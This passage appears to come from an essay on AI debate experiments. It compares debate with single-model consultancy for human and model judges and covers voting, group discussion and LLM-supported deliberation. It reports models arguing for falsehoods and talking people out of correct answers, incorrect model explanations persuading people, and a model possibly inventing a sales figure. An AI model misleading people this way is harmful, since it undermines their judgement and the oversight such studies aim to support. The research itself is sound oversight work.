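In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, writing pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Before showing a debate, the researchers asked people a more general question, in this case whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They kept the numbers of people who answered it correctly and incorrectly roughly equal.

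Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each. The study had 507 human judges in five conditions, and each judged only one debate or consultancy.

| | People | Accuracy | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028). Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

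The debate judges started below chance, so it is less clear that they ended up above it. If 92 people guessed at random, they would match or beat the judges' 57.6 per cent about one time in eleven. Judges whose general belief was wrong rose from 20 to 44 per cent, but they could have expected 50 per cent by dropping that belief and tossing a coin. Their confidence rose too, though, which suggests that many had changed their minds rather than just guessed.

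In another condition, 89 people watched a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 58 per cent, compared with 51 per cent on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance.

Nobody with expertise in these fields checked the statements. The study labels as true the statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

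### What the opponent protects

The figures from the two human studies also show which judges changed their minds. The table gives the share of judges who started with a right answer and gave it up, and the share of those who started with a wrong answer and corrected it.

| | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |
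| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |

Debate corrected about as many mistakes as consultancy did, or slightly fewer. Its advantage was that far fewer people abandoned a correct answer.

The results for mainstream judges suggest that this works because an opponent makes both sides less persuasive, but the false side much more so. A consultant who argued for the truth corrected 78 per cent of the judges who had been wrong, and one who argued for a falsehood misled 61 per cent of those who had been right. In debate, where every judge heard both sides, the figures fell to 43 and 13 per cent.

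Sceptical judges changed their minds in similar ways under both procedures, so this may not hold for everyone. The consultancy groups in both studies were also small once divided in this way. Still, the pattern fits Mercier and Sperber's account, in which listeners find it easier to recognise a good objection than to think of one.

### Models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models they considered weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows these models' accuracy when nobody had told them what to believe.

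| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) and the fall for Gemma (p < .01) were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was close to significant (p = .068). The model also got worse after consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

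The order of the arguments strongly affected the small models. Gemma was right 68 per cent of the time when the true side appeared first and 27 per cent when it appeared second. For Llama the figures were 83 and 42 per cent. These judges did badly largely because they favoured the first speaker, a bias that has little to do with whether lies are persuasive. A developer who used such a judge for training would reward debaters for going first.

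### An uneven comparison

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the people started at 41 per cent and the large models at 85 per cent or more, so the models had much less room to improve. This could explain some of the difference the title suggests between people and models as judges.

Debate multiplied people's odds of being right by about 1.9. The same multiplier would have raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85 to only 92 per cent. GPT-5.2's odds rose by a factor of 1.7, so by this measure debate helped it almost as much as it helped people. The models' high starting accuracy can explain small gains, but not why Claude got worse.

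The relevant facts were probably also in the models' training data. The debaters could tell a person that Concorde was already flying passengers in 1976, but a model trained on that fact would get little from the debate except rhetoric. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which also fits the debates about hidden stories.

The researchers tried to even out the starting points by instructing models to hold a true or a false general belief. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to between 50 and 54 per cent.

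| Judge | All | Told the true belief | Told the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% → 51% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% → 53% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 54% → 61% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% → 60% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

The overall gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were statistically significant. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards the beliefs the researchers had assigned them, which looks like myside bias. But the researchers had told the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps a false answer may therefore be staying in character, unlike a person who mistakenly believes that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft.

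Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges, which they gave detailed human personas. After debate, these judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. A developer can't assume that models and people will judge debates equally well, and so should test each judge separately, on questions it can't already answer.

### Votes and discussions

Several judges might do better than one. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of voting by sorting people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8 per cent before and 65.3 per cent after.

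These were the best results for people in the study, but voting added only a little. Across the three conditions that supplied the judges, people were right about 59 per cent of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 63 per cent of the time. Weighting votes by confidence improved the verdict in only two more groups. Weighting could still be useful, since people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74 per cent of the time.

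When small groups discussed a debate online for three to ten minutes after watching it, their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This result is disappointing for Mercier and Sperber, whose theory predicts that groups who disagree gain from talking. But nobody in these groups could prove what American aviation policy had been, in the way that someone who has solved the card problem can prove the answer to others. They had also all read the same debate, so they had little new to tell one another.

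The researchers ran similar discussions among copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They told some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one, then counted how often a judge in the minority switched sides.

| Panel | Minority told the true belief gave up the right answer | Minority told the false belief adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
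| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than mistaken ones did, the opposite of the "truth wins" pattern in human groups. In uniform panels of three, this difference could be due to chance. The contrast between uniform and mixed panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion improved the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 per cent, but these panels combined different models with different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

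Requiring uniform three-judge panels to agree reduced their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. About 4 per cent of the panels never agreed, and the researchers counted these as wrong, so the scoring could explain much of the fall.

### When a model supplies the arguments

De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, apply Mercier and Sperber's theory to groups of people who use language models. They worry that people accept a model's confident answers without examining them, which would weaken their epistemic vigilance. They also consider models poor opponents in a discussion. A model's objections can feel artificial because it has nothing at stake, and people who see it as an authority may give in too easily. They propose a three-step process in which models instead prepare people to argue with one another.

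1. Each person thinks of a view and reasons for it without a model, so that the view is their own and they want to defend it.
2. A model helps them to express the argument clearly and find support for it. It may praise the idea a little to keep them committed.
3. The model raises likely objections, so that they can improve the argument before the group hears it.

Suppose Nina thinks her shop should open on Sundays. She would write down her reasons, have a model help her present them, and ask it what her colleagues might object to. Her colleagues would then decide whether the argument was good. The plan uses her myside bias to produce a strong case and relies on other people to evaluate it.

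De Jong and colleagues haven't tested this plan. They cite evidence for their worries, including a study in which a model's incorrect explanations often convinced people more than correct ones. The consultancy results also support these worries, since a single model talked many people out of right answers. But models were useful opponents in the debate experiments, where a second model argued the other side. The danger may come more from hearing only one model than from using a model as a challenger.

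The second step could also make the colleagues' job harder. If the model invents a sales figure to support Sunday opening, Nina may not check it. Her colleagues would then hear a polished argument from someone they trust, with no sign that the number came from a model. And if they had all prepared with the same model, they might bring similar arguments and miss the same objections.

The plan should work best when the members of a group know different things. Nina's colleagues might know that the car park is closed on Sundays or that a nearby shop tried opening on Sundays and stopped. The people who discussed Claude's debates had no such knowledge to share.
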